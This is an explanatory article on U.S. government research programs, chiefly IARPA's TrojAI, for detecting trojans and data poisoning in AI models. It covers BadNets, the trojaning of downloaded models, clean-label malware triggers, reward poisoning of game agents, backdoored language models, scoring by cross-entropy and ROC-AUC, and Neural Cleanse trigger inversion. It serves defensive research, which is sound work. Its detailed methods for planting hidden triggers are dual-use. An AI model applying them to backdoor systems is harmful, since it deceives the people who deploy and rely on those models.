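# Government research programs on detecting trojans and poisoned inputs in AI models

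## What a trojaned model is, and why agencies wanted a test for one

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior that someone deliberately puts into an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, a word in a sentence or an event in a game. The model works normally on all other inputs, so its owner has no ordinary reason to suspect it. Starting in 2019, two U.S. government research agencies funded work on this danger. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI program to find out whether software could tell a trojaned model from a clean one. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), its military counterpart, ran GARD, a program on deceptive inputs and poisoned training data.

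### How a model learns a trigger

The early research dealt mostly with image classifiers. A classifier takes an input, say a photograph of a road sign, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list: stop sign, speed limit, warning. Inside it is a neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer computes

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the list of numbers from the layer below, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are stored numbers (weights and biases, usually just called "the weights"), and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Without $\phi$, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Training sets the weights. It usually starts with random ones, runs labelled photographs through the network, measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The network's knowledge of stop signs ends up spread over millions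 of numbers, so an engineer can't open the file and find the rule.

The labelled examples used to train a model serve as its specification, so an attacker who can alter them can add a rule. Suppose the attacker copies some of the stop-sign photographs, pastes a small yellow square on each copy and labels the copies "speed limit". Nothing in the training procedure marks these labels as false. To keep its error low on both the copies and the originals, the network must learn to classify stop signs with the square as speed limits and those without it as stop signs. The yellow square is the trigger, the stop sign is the source class, meaning the category whose examples the trigger affects, and the speed limit is the target class, meaning the wrong answer the model then gives. Altering training examples so that a model learns something the attacker wants is called data poisoning.

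Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, carried out this attack at New York University. They first used handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of the triggered digits. They then used 8,612 photographs of U.S. traffic signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The last column below gives the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan behavior appears. Here, the triggered inputs are stop signs with stickers, and the trojan behavior is classifying them as speed-limit signs.

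| Network | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | none |
| Trigger: yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Trigger: picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Trigger: picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who tests the models on held-back photographs will see the first column of figures and accept all three, because none of those photographs contains a trigger. Accuracy on the target class did fall, by twelve points in the case of the bomb, but the customer would need a clean network for comparison to notice, and a customer who had one would not need another. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows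 that the attack can work on a real sign, but not how often it does.

Their last experiment tested transfer learning, the common practice of taking a trained network and retraining part of it for a new task. They kept the lower layers of a trojaned U.S. network and retrained the upper ones on clean Swedish signs. The trojan weakened but survived the retraining. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than one derived from a clean U.S. network, but 61.6% when the trigger was present, compared with 70.2% for the clean one. When they amplified the connections into the neurons that responded to the trigger twentyfold, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

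In *BadNets* the attacker trains the model. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), the attacker downloads a published model, without its training data, and republishes an altered copy. The attacker first picks a neuron inside the network that responds readily to some patch of the input, then tunes the pixels in that patch until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. Those pixels become the trigger. To replace the missing training data, the attacker generates images for each output. In face recognition, this means adjusting an image until the model identifies it as a given person with near certainty. The images rarely look like the person, but they are good enough for retraining. Finally, the attacker retrains the layers above the chosen neuron on these images, with and without the trigger, so that the neuron's firing leads to the target class and the model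 otherwise behaves as before. On five networks, for tasks from face recognition to steering a car, the altered models gave the attacker's answer on 96.58% of triggered inputs drawn from the original data, while errors on clean inputs rose by 2.35% on average. The attack took minutes to hours to carry out. Liu, Ma and colleagues had released the work as a Purdue University technical report in 2017. That same year, *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) described a similar attack by a vendor who sells a ready-trained network. The name goes back at least to a 2013 article by A. Geigel titled "Neural network trojan", which is listed in the bibliography of *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018).

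### Poisoned data, trojaned models, triggered inputs

A defender can look for signs of an attack in the training data, in the finished model, or in the inputs the model receives after deployment. Discussions of "backdoor defense" often fail to distinguish these tasks, although each requires different materials and assesses something different. The survey *SoK* (2025) separates them into malicious sample detection, backdoor detection and online defense.

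People inspect a training set to find examples to remove, which they can do only if they have the data. One method runs every example through the network and looks for unusual clusters in its internal activity, since poisoned stop signs labeled as speed-limit signs tend to produce a different pattern from real speed-limit signs.

Run-time defenses check whether a given image contains a trigger. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes one, SentiNet, which cuts out the region of the image that led to the model's decision, pastes it onto clean images and checks whether the model now gets those wrong too. This can work only on an input that contains the trigger, so the defender has to wait for an attack.

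Finding a trojan in a finished model means examining the model before anyone uses it, without any poisoned examples or triggered inputs to work from. An early system of this kind, *Neural Cleanse*, tried to reconstruct possible triggers by searching for changes to the pixels of clean inputs that would switch the model's answer. TrojAI worked on this task and, apart from some limited exploration, left the detection of poisoned data and triggered inputs to others.

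None of the three is a defense against evasion attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker doesn't tamper with the model but searches for a change to the input that makes it give a wrong answer. The change may be static too faint to see or a visible patch. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats evasion and poisoning as separate kinds of attack in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). The engineer Kiran Karra explained the difference between trojans and evasion attacks in *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, a press release from Johns Hopkins APL, one of TrojAI's evaluators. He said that a trojan is inserted during training, while an evasion attack happens afterwards.

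A detector can examine a model but not its history, so it is hard to tell a planted trojan from a weakness the model developed by itself. If a patch makes a classifier mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, an attacker may have trained in that behavior, or the network may have learned it without any attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of TrojAI, describes false alarms as a major problem throughout and lists evasion attacks and poor training among the causes. The evaluators tried to make their test models accurate and hard to fool so that a planted trigger would stand out, but they did not fully succeed.

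### The buyer's position

The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), which invited research teams to apply, describes the program's threat model, meaning its assumptions about the attacker and defender. A buyer has received a model that somebody else trained. The buyer has everything that comes with it, including the weights and source code, can run it on inputs, and may have a few clean examples of the kind of data it handles. The buyer lacks the training data, the training logs, and a trusted copy to compare it with, and does not know how a trojan, if there is one, got in. Software has to use what the buyer has to produce a probability that the model contains a trojan, without human help. The rules forbid trying every possible trigger, and the organizers intended to make the number of possible triggers too large for that anyway.

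The Army Research Office gave three reasons why protecting the training data would not be enough. Modern training sets, with up to a billion crowdsourced examples, are too large to clean or monitor. Many models are adapted from other models found online, and a vendor may be malicious, hacked or merely incompetent. These are reasons to check the finished model, even if precautions are also taken earlier. The program was meant to find out whether such a check is possible.

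The solicitation also explains that a trojan is useful to an attacker only if its trigger is rare in normal use, because a common trigger would activate it during testing. The attacker should be able to produce the trigger at will or know when it will appear. IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. A trojan makes it classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

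In 2019, nobody had caught an adversary planting a trojan in a model, and that had hardly changed when the program ended. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, that most public cases are academic demonstrations, and that TrojAI's detection methods had not identified any coordinated attack when run on models from public repositories. That last finding is only as reliable as the detection methods. Other researchers did find model files in a repository that carried malicious code, a cruder attack that needs no trigger. The case for the program rested on how easy it is to plant a trojan. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins laboratory took only hours to train one into a copy of a popular vision network, which then mistook people wearing the trigger for teddy bears.

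### Scoring a detector

Attack success rate measures how well a trojan works. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, TrojAI program manager Kristopher Reese put the rate at 90 to 95% for some of the test models. TrojAI measured detector performance separately, in two ways.

Cross-entropy is a penalty on the probabilities that a detector states. Let $y$ be 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, and let $p$ be the detector's probability of a trojan. The penalty for that model is

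$$-\left[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

and the detector's score is the average over all models, lower being better. A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.693. Calling a clean model trojaned with probability 0.9 costs 2.3, with 0.99 it costs 4.6, and with certainty the penalty is infinite. For each stage of the program the solicitation set the goal of closing half the distance between guessing and perfection, which for an even mix of trojaned and clean models meant 0.347.

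ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the probabilities a detector assigns, not on their size. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are nine pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. The trojaned model scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

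The same six answers have a cross-entropy of 0.40, which would have missed the program's goal. Something very similar happened in the first round of TrojAI, where each round was a challenge with its own task, models and leaderboard. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), one team's detector reached an ROC-AUC of 0.895 on models that NIST had held back, with a cross-entropy of 0.399. Reese and colleagues found that the early detectors were often right but assigned poor probabilities to their answers, and that teams were working on fixing the probabilities, for instance by never answering close to 0 or 1. The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. However, ROC-AUC does not supply the cut-off that a buyer needs. In the example, any cut-off low enough to catch all three trojaned models also wrongly flags the clean one at 0.5.

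### The program, 2018 to 2026

IARPA posted a draft of the TrojAI solicitation on December 7, 2018, as Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA* reported. It presented the program to possible applicants on February 26, 2019, which the final report treats as the announcement date. The solicitation followed on May 2, 2019, and work began in 2020. The program was to last two years and fund eight to ten senior researchers at a fifth of their time and 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year. In 2022 IARPA extended it into a second phase, which covered more kinds of model and included removing trojans as well as finding them.

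Four organizations led the contracted research teams, which IARPA calls performers: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, the research institute SRI International, and Peraton Labs, which joined in 2020 as Perspecta Labs. Universities did much of the work under them. Boston University's *IARPA TrojAI Phase 2* (2022) names the university and Stony Brook as SRI's partners, and the final report also lists researchers from Purdue, Indiana, Massachusetts, Maryland and San Diego. Two of those researchers, Xiangyu Zhang and Shiqing Ma, had helped invent the attack on downloaded models described above.

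Four other institutions did the testing: NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sandia National Laboratories. NIST ran the public leaderboard and the sequestered tests, in which a detector runs on the evaluator's machines against models that the detector's developers never see. The last rounds date from late 2024, and the final report is dated January 23, 2026.

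## How TrojAI built and scored its test models

To measure a detector, the evaluators needed models they already knew to be clean or trojaned. Nobody had a collection of trojaned models from real attacks, so they made their own. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in the published rounds, roughly half of them trojaned, with weights totaling 3,258.6 GB. The smallest are networks of a few layers, and the largest are language models with up to 9 billion weights. The 194 language models take up a quarter of the storage.

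Academic groups had mostly tested their attacks and defenses on a few networks with a few triggers, and it was unclear how far the results applied to other triggers, data or ways of planting the trojan. In *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley described tools from the Johns Hopkins laboratory for producing trojaned models in bulk. As a trial, they trained a large set of trojaned classifiers for handwritten digits and ran *Neural Cleanse*, which flagged about 18% of them. They also found that whether a trojan took hold depended on the trigger, the share of altered examples, and the batch size, which is the number of examples the network processes between weight updates.

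### One road-sign model from start to finish

The first four rounds used classifiers for road signs. For a second-round model with ten classes and one trigger, the evaluators started with ten signs out of 600 invented designs. Their software tilted each sign as if a driver saw it from an angle and pasted it onto a street photograph from the driving datasets KITTI or Cityscapes or from a collection of Swedish roads. It also added noise, rotated images by up to 30 degrees, mirrored them and shifted them slightly, because a usable classifier has to handle these variations. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* gives the ranges for the round. For instance, a sign covered between 20% and 80% of the background, and about half of the models had no rain in their training images.

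The trigger was a polygon with three to twelve sides, in one random color, placed on the face of the sign. For example, the evaluators might want a model to classify signs of class 2, the source class, as class 3, the target class, when they carried this polygon. The software from Johns Hopkins keeps a table with one row per image, listing the file, the true label, the label used in training, and whether the image contains the trigger. For an unaltered image of sign 2, the last three entries are 2, 2 and "false", and with the polygon added they are 2, 3 and "true". Across the round, altered images made up 1% to 50% of the images in the target class.

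A network trained on these images could keep its error low by learning that the polygon means class 3, whatever sign is underneath. To prevent that, the evaluators often also pasted the polygon on signs of other classes and left those labels correct, so the network had to learn the combination of sign and polygon.

TrojAI then trained each model from random weights, using one of more than twenty standard network designs, and ran the acceptance checks. Karra and colleagues measure accuracy on three groups of test images: those without the trigger, those with it, and clean images from the classes that the trigger affects. They measure the third group separately because an average over all classes can hide a drop in accuracy on one of them, as it did with the speed-limit signs in *BadNets*.

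NIST required the models in each of the first three rounds to classify signs with more than 99% accuracy. The documentation for those rounds gives no minimum attack success rate, but later rounds had explicit minimums. In round 15, where the models answered questions about a passage of text, a trojaned model had to reach an F1 score above 0.75 on clean questions and on triggered ones. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when an answer leaves out correct words or adds wrong ones. For the language models of April 2024, every trigger had to have an attack success rate of at least 95%.

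NIST separately released 28,235 models that had been left out of the rounds, totaling another 1,232.3 GB. Some had missed the criteria for accuracy or attack success rate, and others were extras. NIST warns in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* that these models may be poorly trained. More than half, 15,464, were left over from a single round on text in March 2021.

Because of its acceptance checks, TrojAI mostly tested detectors on trojans that work reliably. An attacker who gets many chances might accept a trojan that works only occasionally. To test such cases, the Software Engineering Institute ran the existing detectors on leftover models from round 15 in which the trigger seldom worked. The median loss in ROC-AUC was under 0.05, so the detectors in that round did not depend on reliable trojans. Some of the best detectors for the 2024 language models lost far more in the same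 kind of test.

Some of the evaluators' own labels were also wrong. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the documentation of round 1, lists four training models and two test models that were labeled "trojaned" but had no trigger because of a software bug. A detector that correctly gave each of those two test models a 1% chance of a trojan would receive a loss of 4.6 on each. Across the 100 test models, that would add 0.09 to its average cross-entropy, a significant amount when the goal for the round was an average below 0.3465. In round 5, some models labeled clean contained trojans.

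### What could set off a trojan, and what it did

A class-conditional trigger works on only one source class, while a global trigger makes the model classify every sign as the target class. With 25 classes, a search for triggers has to cover 25 possible targets for a global trigger but 600 possible pairs of source and target for a class-conditional one. Round 2 had triggers that affected one class, two classes or all classes.

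The program later put up to four triggers in one model. The triggers could attack different classes or share a source class. For example, a red polygon could make the model label class 2 images as class 3, while a blue one made it label them as class 4. The evaluators made triggers that shared a source class visibly different because the network could not otherwise learn to tell them apart. They limited each model to four triggers because each additional one made accidental misclassifications more likely.

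Some triggers worked only under an additional condition, such as position or color. For example, a polygon might have an effect only at the lower left of the sign, or only when it was red. A detector that finds the right shape but tests it in the wrong place or color will not activate the trigger.

For another family of triggers, the evaluators applied a color filter to the whole image, such as an Instagram-style sepia tone. Many detection methods look for a small patch that changes the model's answer. In the image round of September 2022, however, detectors' accuracy on trojaned models fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was a filter. Reese and colleagues suggest that altering the entire image is easier to detect than a subtle local change.

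The size of a polygon trigger seems to have mattered less. In round 1, NIST varied the network design, the trigger's size (around 6% or 20% of the sign) and the share of altered images (around 10% or 50%), and found that none of the three predicted how well detectors scored on a model.

Object detectors draw a labelled box around each object in a picture, so the evaluators could vary a trojan's effect as well as its trigger. A trojan could mislabel a box, move it, add a false one or delete it. In one example, the model finds every zebra in a herd except the one with a patch on it. The evaluators placed other triggers in the background, where they affected every object of a class. They also gave some polygon triggers a texture to make them harder to reconstruct.

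### Text, games and malware

A text trigger is a word or short phrase inserted in the input. In an example that comes with the Johns Hopkins software, adding a trigger sentence to a positive film review makes the classifier rate the review as negative. A string of random words will hardly ever turn up by accident, but a reader may notice it. Using a common idiom instead avoids notice, although ordinary users may type it and set off the trojan. The program did not try a text equivalent of the image filter, such as a writing style.

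Game-playing agents have no labelled training set to alter. An agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards, so the evaluators changed the rewards. In LavaWorld, the simplest of their games, the agent must cross a grid to a green square without stepping into lava, and sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it. If it arrives at step $t$ out of a maximum of $T$, its reward is

$$R = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{T}$$

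which comes to 0.55 for an agent that needs half the permitted steps. In part of the training the trigger was present, and then stepping into lava earned the reward and reaching the green square earned nothing. The result is an agent that crosses safely until it sees the trigger.

The first LavaWorld trigger was a rescaling of the numbers that encode the agent's view. An attacker could use it only by tampering with the signal between the sensor and the network, which is a strong assumption. For the next version, the evaluators scattered the lava at random and used a cross of five lava squares as the trigger, a pattern that can occur in normal play but rarely does. Later games continued the move toward triggers that can occur in play. In one, the trigger was a pattern of wall colors that the agent had to remember after it was out of sight. In another, the trigger was other moving objects flanking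 or following a wheeled robot, which then drove into an obstacle.

For most of the malware classifiers, the evaluators used a clean-label attack, in which every training label is correct, so checking for false labels does not reveal the attack. They inserted the trigger into harmless files and kept the label "harmless". The network learns to associate the trigger with harmless files, so it classifies malicious files that contain the trigger as harmless.

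The trigger also had to leave the file valid. In the PDF set, the classifier read 135 numbers per document, such as the page count and the number of JavaScript objects. The evaluators used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's decision, to find the 3 to 30 numbers that mattered most to a clean model. They set those numbers to values that were especially common or rare in the data, and kept only the combinations that could be turned back into a working PDF. For Android apps, they changed only the permissions and hardware listed in the app's manifest. For network traffic, they changed only the packet's content, not its header.

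### Making a planted trigger stand out

TrojAI required 99% accuracy from its models so that detectors would not flag ordinary confusion between two classes as a trojan. The requirement did not protect the models against evasion attacks, which work even on very accurate networks.

Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, told participants that the program was moving on from round 2 partly because of concerns about false positives in its data. The new models were of the same kind, except that the evaluators had trained them to resist evasion. This is called adversarial training, and it solves

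$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ the error. The inner part is a search for the change $\delta$ that raises the error most while changing no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer despite this change. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* records the settings. $\epsilon$ was 4, 8 or 16 steps on a brightness scale of 255, and the evaluators attacked 10% or 30% of the batches in this way. One of their two methods, projected gradient descent, built up the change in 2 to 16 small moves. The other used a single larger move, which took less computation.

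Adversarial training with a limit of 16 brightness steps covers faint static over the whole image, but a visible polygon changes a few pixels by far more than that. So a network could undergo this training and still be vulnerable to a patch that no attacker had trained into it. False alarms continued, and Reese and colleagues report that they sometimes correlated with the amount of adversarial training a clean model had received.

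### The rounds

The table gives the number of models in each set. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists the sets in order by name, while the final report and NIST's data records often use round numbers. Round numbers in parentheses are inferred from that order. Four sets fall between rounds 15 and 19, but only three round numbers are available for them. The two sets on network traffic probably share one, since the second is a corrected version of the first with randomized network addresses. The dates come from the sets' names and can be off by a month or two. Round 3, for example, is named "dec2020" but opened on October 29.

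| Round | Date | Task of the models | Train | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jun 2020 | Road signs | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Aug 2020 | Road signs | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | Dec 2020 | Road signs | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| 4 | Feb 2021 | Road signs | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| 5 | Mar 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| 6 | Apr 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | 48 | 480 | 480 |
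| 7 | May 2021 | Finding names in text | 192 | 384 | 384 |
| 8 | Sep 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| 9 | Jan 2022 | Three text tasks | 210 | 420 | 420 |
| 10 | Aug 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| 11 | Sep 2022 | Image classification | 288 | 216 | 216 |
| 12 | Dec 2022 | PDF malware | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 13 | Feb 2023 | Object detection | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| (14) | Jul 2023 | LavaWorld | 238 | 238 | 238 |
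| 15 | Aug 2023 | Question answering | 120 | 240 | none |
| (16) | Aug 2023 | LavaWorld, random lava | 222 | 296 | 296 |
| (17) | Nov 2023 | Android malware | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| (18) | Feb 2024 | Botnet traffic | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| (18) | Mar 2024 | Botnet traffic, corrected | 384 | 48 | 48 |
| 19 | Apr 2024 | Language models | 12 | 12 | none |
| – | Jun 2024 | Image classifiers, repair | 287 | 24 | none |
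| – | Aug 2024 | Malware packers | 120 | 462 | 462 |
| – | Sep 2024 | Maze with memory | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| – | Oct 2024 | Wheeled robot | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| – | Oct 2024 | Language models, repair | 2 | 21 | none |
| – | Oct 2024 | Language models | 11 | 136 | none |
| – | Dec 2024 | Cybersecurity ("cyber-git") | 60 | 60 | 60 |

According to the Round 9 page in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the models did the same three tasks as in the earlier text rounds: sentiment classification, named-entity recognition and question answering. The round's name, "nlp-summary", is misleading, and the final report lists it under summarization. In the two repair sets, teams had to remove trojans instead of finding them. NIST scored them on fidelity, which is the share of the trojan removed multiplied by the share of the model's ability kept.

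NIST published the training models with labels showing which were trojaned, and teams used them to build their detectors. With a thousand labelled examples, a team can train a second AI model to separate trojaned from clean networks, but that model may learn some habit of the people who made the set. Reese and colleagues write that detectors easily overfitted in this way, to the training models or to the peculiarities of a round. Teams immediately solved round 5, which had 1,656 training models. The next set, a month later, had 48. Over time the evaluators deliberately released fewer training models, in some cases one clean and one trojaned, because a buyer checking a new kind of model will not have a thousand labelled copies of it. The decline was uneven, and the March 2024 set had 384.

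### Trained from scratch or fine-tuned

An attacker can plant a trojan by poisoning data in either of two ways: training a network from random weights on the altered examples, or fine-tuning a finished network by training it on them for a while longer. The evaluators preferred to train from scratch when feasible.

Their reason was that fine-tuning makes weight analysis, which judges a model from its stored numbers, too easy. Fine-tuned copies of a network stay close to the original, so a detector can subtract the original weights $\theta_0$ from the suspect model's weights $\theta$ and look for anything odd in the small difference $\theta - \theta_0$. This comparison doesn't work for networks trained from different random starts, because they may do the same job equally well with entirely different weights. They may even have the same weights in a different order, since shuffling the neurons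 of a layer along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. According to the final report, trigger inversion, the search for an input pattern that makes a model misbehave, worked better on models trained from scratch.

Training large models from scratch cost too much, so TrojAI fine-tuned published ones instead. The object-detection rounds were among the first to do this, and every language-model round did. Fine-tuning is realistic in that an attacker may well republish an altered copy of a popular model under a similar name. But it also gives the defender a trusted copy to compare with, which the buyer in the program's threat model lacked. A good result for weight analysis on fine-tuned models therefore applies to buyers who know which public model theirs came from and can still get it.

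### The sequestered test

NIST had teams submit their detectors instead of sending them the test models, because it wanted software that works alone and people with the models could have examined them individually and worked out the answers by hand. Each team packed its detector and everything the detector needed into a single file, a Singularity container, and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. A NIST machine checked for new files about every ten minutes, copied each one into a virtual machine with no network connection, ran it there on the hidden models, and posted the score on the leaderboard.

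In round 2, detectors had 24 hours to examine 144 models, or ten minutes each. Round 3 doubled the number of models and extended the limit to 36 hours, which left seven and a half minutes per model on one graphics processor. These limits favor quick methods over slower ones, such as a search that tries every pair of classes in a 25-class model. Because research code tends to break when it runs unattended, NIST also ran a second queue for debugging, which had a few public models and a 30-minute limit, according to NIST's *System Architecture*.

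Teams could submit roughly every twelve hours, and a team that keeps adjusting its detector based on the score will slowly fit it to the hidden test models. To catch this, NIST waited until round 1 closed, then took every detector that had met the cross-entropy goal on the test set and ran it on the 100 holdout models. The teams IceTorch and Perspecta met the goal again, scoring 0.225 and 0.281, while two others missed it, scoring 0.399 and 0.414. NIST concluded that the participants as a group had not overfitted. The margins of error for the two that missed were about 0.12, so 100 models were too few to tell overfitting from bad luck.

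A good score on the holdout set is still weak evidence that a detector will work on models made in another way, because the evaluators produced all three sets by the same process. NIST's *Results* warns that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate how good a detection algorithm is in general.

### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

At first NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, and a few confident errors could ruin the score of a good detector. Suppose a detector examines 50 trojaned and 50 clean models and is right about 45 of each. It answers 0.999 when it believes a model is trojaned and 0.001 when it believes a model is clean. Each correct answer costs 0.001 and each error costs 6.908, so its score is

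$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 6.908 \approx 0.692$$

That is barely better than the 0.693 for always answering 0.5. Now the team adds one line of code that lowers every probability above 0.9 to 0.9 and raises every one below 0.1 to 0.1. Correct answers become more expensive, at 0.105 each, but errors now cost only 2.303:

$$0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.325$$

Clipping the probabilities takes the detector from worthless to meeting the program's goal, although the detector still makes the same ten mistakes. Its ROC-AUC is 0.90 both before and after clipping (counting ties as half), because clipping does not change how it ranks the models.

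The program switched to ROC-AUC because teams were spending a good deal of time on such adjustments instead of on finding trojans. The drawback is that ROC-AUC does not reward accurate probabilities, and a buyer who reads "90% likely to be trojaned" would want that number to be accurate.

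## Image classifiers, 2020 to 2021: searching for the trigger

TrojAI's rules forbade detectors to try every possible trigger, but a detector can start with a meaningless patch and improve it step by step until the model gives a wrong answer. This is trigger inversion, which Reese and colleagues call arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitive rounds. Researchers from Purdue University and SRI built their detectors for the road-sign rounds on *Neural Cleanse*, which a group at UC Santa Barbara, the University of Chicago and Virginia Tech published in 2019.

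### One search for each class

Suppose a model sorts road signs into ten classes and contains a global trigger, a small yellow square that makes it classify any sign as class 3. In a clean model, turning every sign into class 3 would probably take a large change, such as covering most of the sign with a picture of sign 3. In the trojaned model the square is enough. Let $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ be the smallest change that moves all images into class $i$, let $t$ be the target class, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of its trigger. *Neural Cleanse* relies on

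$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The first inequality must hold if the trigger works on every image. The second relies on the assumption that the attacker chose a small trigger and that no other class is easy to imitate.

To measure these changes, *Neural Cleanse* describes a trigger by two sets of numbers. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a color for every pixel. The mask $m$ gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far the pattern covers the original image $x$:

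$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

Where the mask is 0 the image is unchanged, and where it is 1 only the pattern remains. For each class $y_t$ in turn, the software looks for the mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean images, $f$ is the model, and $\ell$ is large when the model's answer is far from $y_t$. The sum of the mask's entries, $|m|$, is roughly the number of pixels covered. The first term favors a trigger that works, the second favors a small one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

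The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but the weights stay fixed and the mask and pattern change. At each step, the software calculates whether slightly raising each number in the mask and pattern would raise or lower the total, then moves that number in the direction that lowers the total. The mask can take values between 0 and 1 because a pixel that could only be on or off would have no slope to follow. The software also adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the classifier still assigns more than 99% of the images to the chosen class while the mask shrinks.

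Ten classes give ten masks. Say their sizes, in pixels and in order, are 30, 84, 90, 94, 98, 102, 106, 108, 112 and 120. The median is 100. The distances from it are 70, 16, 10, 6, 2, 2, 6, 8, 12 and 20, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 9. *Neural Cleanse* multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the data follow a bell curve, and divides each mask's distance by the result. For the smallest mask this gives

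$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|30-100|}{1.4826\times 9} \approx 5.2$$

A mask smaller than the median counts as an outlier if its index is above 2. The 30-pixel mask meets this test, so the detector reports a trojan and identifies that mask's class as the target. The next smallest mask, at 84 pixels, has an index of only 1.2. Medians work well here because one extreme value barely changes them, whereas it would inflate a standard deviation and make the outlier harder to detect.

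If a clean model has one sign that happens to be easy to imitate, that sign's mask might have 70 pixels instead of 30. The median absolute deviation would still be 9 and the index would be 2.2, so the detector would raise a false alarm.

In the original tests, on six trojaned models and their clean counterparts, all the trojaned models had an index above 3 and all the clean ones were below 2. Four of the trojaned models had small white squares planted by the *BadNets* method, and the patch recovered by inversion appeared in the same place as the real one, with some pixels missing or discolored. The other two came from the attack on downloaded models. Their recovered patches were in a different place and far smaller, in one case 311 pixels against 3,481. These patches still set off the same trojans, which is enough for detection, but a defender who checks inputs for the recovered patch may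 miss the attacker's.

### Why the search can succeed

TrojAI researchers found that a trojaned model's output tends to change slowly around images that carry the trigger. An approximate trigger therefore still works to some degree, and gradient descent can improve it step by step. If the trojan reacted only to an exact arrangement of pixels, gradient descent would have no signal to follow. An attacker who wants to use a sticker on a real road needs this tolerance anyway, because no camera records the sticker the same way twice.

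The pattern also has to work on many images, because evasion attacks can fool almost any model on a single image with a change made for that image. One patch that fools a model on every image is harder to find, unless someone has trained the model to respond to one.

According to Reese and colleagues, inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, in the features inside the network as well as in pixels. *Neural Cleanse* reports tests of the limits of this assumption. On 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs, the outlier test failed when the trigger was a white square larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, because its mask was as big as those of the ordinary classes. The test also failed when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own trigger, because small masks were then no longer unusual. When nine triggers led to one class, a single run found only one of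 them. Researchers have also published attacks designed to defeat trigger inversion.

### Too many searches for ten minutes

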